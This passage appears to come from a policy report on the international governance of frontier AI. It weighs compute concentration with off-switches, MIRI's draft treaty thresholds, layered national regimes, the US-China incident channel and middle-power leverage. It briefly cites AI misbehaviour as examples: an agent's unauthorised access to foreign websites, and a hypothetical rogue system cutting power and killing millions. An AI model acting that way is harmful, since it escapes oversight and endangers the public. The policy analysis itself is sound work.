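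### Concentration by agreement

Fewer sites would be easier to watch and attack. Khoja has suggested that states might centralise their computing to preserve mutual vulnerability, with each leaving its AI project open to sabotage as a guarantee of good behaviour. If an attack had a 70% chance of disabling any one site, it would completely halt a three-site project 34% of the time and a 20-site project less than 0.1% of the time.

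Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a single American programme to build superintelligence, because they would see it as a bid for dominance. If Washington merged the projects of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Beijing would have one organisation to monitor instead of three, which could make the project easier to deter. But the project would also be more frightening to Beijing, because it would control about 4.5 million H100-equivalents on the December 2025 figures, more than two and a half times as many as OpenAI alone.

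The agreement therefore has to settle who can inspect the sites and who can shut them down. Concentration reduces rivals' fear of a secret breakthrough only if they have inspectors in the building and a means of stopping the work. Otherwise, it just gives them a larger target. Rivals also need access before the computing is concentrated, because without it the state would appear, for at least some months, to be running exactly the kind of national project that "Superintelligence Strategy" warns about.

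A 2026 proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is meant to settle these questions by taking frontier computing out of national control. An international organisation would gather most of it in one or a few remote, secure facilities, starting with existing large training centres. AI research that used more than a set amount of computing could take place only there, and the organisation would lower that limit as algorithms improved. Private firms could no longer run their own frontier projects.

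Several parties could stop dangerous work under this plan. The organisation could cut off a member's access to advanced models, then to computing in general. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could trigger remote off-switches. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a facility. Facilities would be located far from populated areas to limit casualties.

The minority rule improves on independent sabotage. Suppose ten states each have a 50% chance of voting to stop a project that breaks the rules and a 10% chance of mistakenly voting to stop one that complies.

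| States needed to act | Chance of stopping a violator | Chance of stopping a compliant project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 7% |
| 5 of 10 | 62% | 0.2% |

If the states judged independently, requiring three votes would still stop nearly all violators and would rarely lead to a mistake. But if three close allies always followed one another's lead, any one of them could in effect close the facility for everyone. The voting rule also doesn't cover missile strikes, so the most alarmed state could still act alone, although the serious consequences of a strike would discourage it.

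The most serious objection is that whoever ran the organisation would control the most capable AI systems in the world, with no competitor to expose mistakes or offer an alternative. The proposal would limit the organisation's own use of advanced AI, appoint its leaders for fixed terms and let a minority of states impose a pause. These are reasonable safeguards against an open grab for power. They would be less useful if leaders gradually came to depend on the systems for advice, or if a government sent troops into the facility on its territory. Other states could respond by disabling the chips, but if the facility also ran everyday AI services, their own hospitals and companies would lose access to them.

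Chips left outside the arrangement would also be a danger. If members handed over 90% of the world's computing, the remaining 10% would still be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Google DeepMind used in December 2025. A state that secretly kept much of it could run a frontier project while everyone else waited for permission.

The proposal takes the European Coal and Steel Community as its institutional model. The French foreign minister suggested that body in May 1950, and it began work in the summer of 1952. However, its six members were democracies that depended on the United States for their security. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a less encouraging precedent. The United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which would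 have had no veto over punishment, refused. A state that leads in AI would also have to decide when to give up its lead, and its rivals would have the same reason to distrust the timetable.

### A treaty with an earlier red line

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would stop most frontier development long before an intelligence recursion. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and required members to declare runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit in two standard servers, and inspectors would monitor it. The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI development more efficient, while letting people keep using current applications.

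Its training limit is far below any that a government has adopted. The table shows how many H100s would reach each limit in 100 days, at the speed assumed in the Grok 4 example.

| Line | Operations | H100s for 100 days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ban on training | 10²⁴ | 290 | Proposed |
| European Union's presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | In force |
| California's law on frontier developers | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | In force |
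| China's draft export licence for model weights | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Proposed |
| Training of Grok 4, for comparison | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | Completed in 2025 |

The limit on cluster size leaves a wide margin. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the ban. But if research continued and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after two years the same cluster could get there in under seven months. This is why MIRI would limit research as well as chips, although inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can supervise ideas.

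Registration on this scale would be a large task. If 1% of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips stood in clusters of 20, inspectors would have 10,000 small clusters to check, many of them in universities and ordinary companies. Chemical-weapons inspectors have recently made 200 visits a year, and at that pace it would take 50 years to visit each cluster once. Moving the chips into fewer buildings would reduce the work but cause some inconvenience to owners who pose no danger.

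Members would enforce the agreement themselves, without an international police force. They would watch each other through inspections and intelligence, deny chips to countries outside the agreement and put economic pressure on those countries. If a country still appeared to be heading for superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls protective actions as a last resort, up to sabotage or military force. Attacking a country that had never joined would raise the same legal problems as any other maiming attack, because that country would not have accepted the limit. The treaty would therefore still rely on deterrence, but it would make the red line easier to see.

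An early line is also harder to defend with a credible threat. Having 17 unregistered H100s would clearly cross such a line, but no state would go to war over them. A rival might well attack to stop an intelligence recursion, which would cross a late line, but it would have trouble telling that one had begun. Under MIRI's agreement, member states could punish small violations within their borders with fines and confiscation. They would probably tolerate several violations by a defiant outsider before using force, so the outsider could make progress through a series of small violations, a tactic known as salami slicing.

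The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, predicts that China would sign limits on AI and cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. The Soviet Union's conduct gives this argument some support. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's true size mainly from defectors. The convention had no inspectors, however, so the case is a strong argument against trusting signatures but a weaker one against an agreement backed by chip counts and data centre monitoring.

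Commercial interests are a bigger obstacle. Unlike a ban on nerve gas, MIRI's limit would end the main business of every frontier developer. Governments would also give up the military and economic gains they expect from better models. They might accept this if they came to believe, as MIRI does, that continued progress would probably end in disaster, but without that belief, even perfect verification would not persuade them to join.

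### Different rules for states, firms and everyone else

Because no single tool suits every actor, a layered regime would combine three. Rival governments would deter each other from bids for dominance, host states would license and audit the firms on their territory, and everyone would try to keep the most dangerous means away from criminals and terrorists. Parts of all three layers already exist.

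| Layer | In place in late 2026 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence between major states | Ability to spy and sabotage; a US–China dialogue | Public red lines and agreed inspections |
| Control of firms by host states | EU powers over models on its market; state reporting laws; voluntary testing; Chinese filing rules | Licences to train, and routine checks on unreleased models |
| Denial for everyone else | Chip export controls; firms' own limits on dangerous capabilities | A way to recall open models |

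The European Union has the strongest general law. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach this level. It must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

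These powers depend on sales in Europe. The Commission can make an American developer choose between changing a model and losing European customers, but it cannot enter a laboratory in California and stop an intelligence recursion there. Ansari also points out that neither European nor American authorities have an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report. DeepSeek-V3, which outscored the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index, took a third of the operations needed to trigger the European presumption.

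American states have gone further than Congress. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, where a recursion would begin. Its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a sign of catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered the Medicare breach. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require incident reports within 72 hours.

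Neither state can refuse permission for a training run. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI plans to spend about that much on compute every ten minutes in 2026. The laws therefore do more to inform officials than to deter a firm that expects to win a race. Federal arrangements, including the September accord, are voluntary, except for emergency measures such as the June export order.

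Washington has also removed one of its legal tools. The November chip rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Nobody had ever enforced the requirement. A month before the cancellation, China's commerce ministry had proposed export licences for weights.

Each layer deals with different actors, so the layers do not reliably back each other up. If three layers each independently stopped 70% of dangerous projects, only 2.7% would get past all of them, but some actors may face only one layer. Chip controls do not apply to an American frontier laboratory, and its host state may want it to succeed, so a foreign threat could be the only serious restraint left. A criminal with a downloaded model faces no foreign threat and needs few chips. The regime's strength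 against any one actor depends on the layer designed for that actor, and the weakest layer is the host state's control over its own leaders.

Licensing could strengthen that layer. A government could require a licence for training or large-scale automated research above a certain level, place auditors inside licensed firms, and suspend a firm's licence if the auditors found a breach. Rivals would then have an official who could answer their questions and act on a demand to stop. They would still have to trust the auditors, because a government could license its own firms to do the work it wants others to give up.

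### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Such a regime would most need the US and Chinese governments, and their dialogue is the only direct link between them. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calls it an "AI" dialogue, in otherwise almost identical announcements that appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In mid-November the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

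Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for the channel to work, each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on when to notify each other. He expects an agent's unauthorised access to foreign websites to be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would have covered the Medicare breach, but Chan's probably would not have.

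Neither the United States nor China has an obvious institution to run the system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several American agencies are competing to lead a voluntary evaluation process, while China has at least nine interested bodies but none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. It predicts that a layered arrangement, rather than a single treaty, will emerge over one to two years or more. Such an arrangement would suit a regime with many developers quite well, since technical staff could agree on tests and reports without first settling which country may lead.

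Chip controls make the talks harder. The November rule came out three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures that week, and the summit produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A state trying to deny its rival the means to develop AI will struggle to persuade it that inspections are for their common safety. It could offer more chips in return for inspections, but the American bills heading for passage would tighten the controls.

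Some American analysts want the dialogue to be limited to discussion. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against binding commitments and verifiable targets, because the United States might slow down while China did not. It favors something like the Cold War hotline, which helped in crises without limiting weapons. A hotline could prevent a mistaken attack, but it would give neither government new evidence about what the other's laboratories are doing.

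Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the company Gladstone AI and advise US officials on AI risk, think a treaty is very unlikely under present conditions. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that the Senate would have to ratify a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and that nobody yet has technology that could reliably verify Chinese compliance. The brothers expect a deal only after an "AI Chernobyl", such as a rogue system that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. They think Trump and Xi would then negotiate directly, so they want the United States to begin preparing enforcement tools now.

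The Senate objection is less decisive than the verification objection. The Senate never ratified the SALT II arms treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986. Presidents can also make agreements without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, though Donald Trump withdrew from that agreement three years later. An informal deal could therefore start quickly after a disaster, but it might not last. Ansari's timetable makes the verification problem harder to dismiss. If on-chip metering takes more than five years to develop and spread, leaders who meet the week after a catastrophe will have to rely on inspectors, power meters and customer records.

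Harris's opinion of treaties may depend on the circumstances. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, published in July, took his position as a sign that people who distrust China can come to favour agreements once they understand the dangers of AI. In later remarks he doubts that a treaty is achievable before a disaster, which is compatible with favouring one.

### What middle powers could do

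The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have no frontier developer, but they supply the chips that the leaders need, or the machines and materials to make them. They could make their exports conditional on safety rules that apply to American and Chinese developers alike. Washington's own controls do not include such rules. Imposing these conditions would put a lot at risk for the supplier countries. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, according to Eastland, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection.

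Countries that host data centres can find out who uses them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. If many hosts collected the same information and shared it, a developer would find it harder to split a large project into pieces that look small in each country. The new American rule encourages this, since hosts may otherwise face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

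Middle powers could also provide technical judgements that neither superpower would accept from the other. The UK's AISI has tested models from both American and Chinese companies. A group of such institutes could examine an alleged breach and publish a finding before anyone attacked, although both governments would have to let them see unreleased models.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy gives Europe a more confrontational role. France, Britain and other willing states would start a coalition, perhaps with only a few members at first, and warn that they might intervene if anyone automated AI research outside a cooperative framework. The coalition would plan to escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks to missile strikes, hoping that early warnings would frighten leading states into cooperating before it took the severe steps. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, so a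 retaliating state would have to take them seriously.

Such warnings would increase the number of governments able to veto an AI project, and so the chance of a mistaken attack. They would also be hard to believe, because France would be threatening data centres in the United States, an ally with far greater military and economic power, over work that the American government might not acknowledge. The plan's author thinks France is unlikely to act before AI has substantially automated AI research, and is unsure whether the approach as a whole would do more good than harm.
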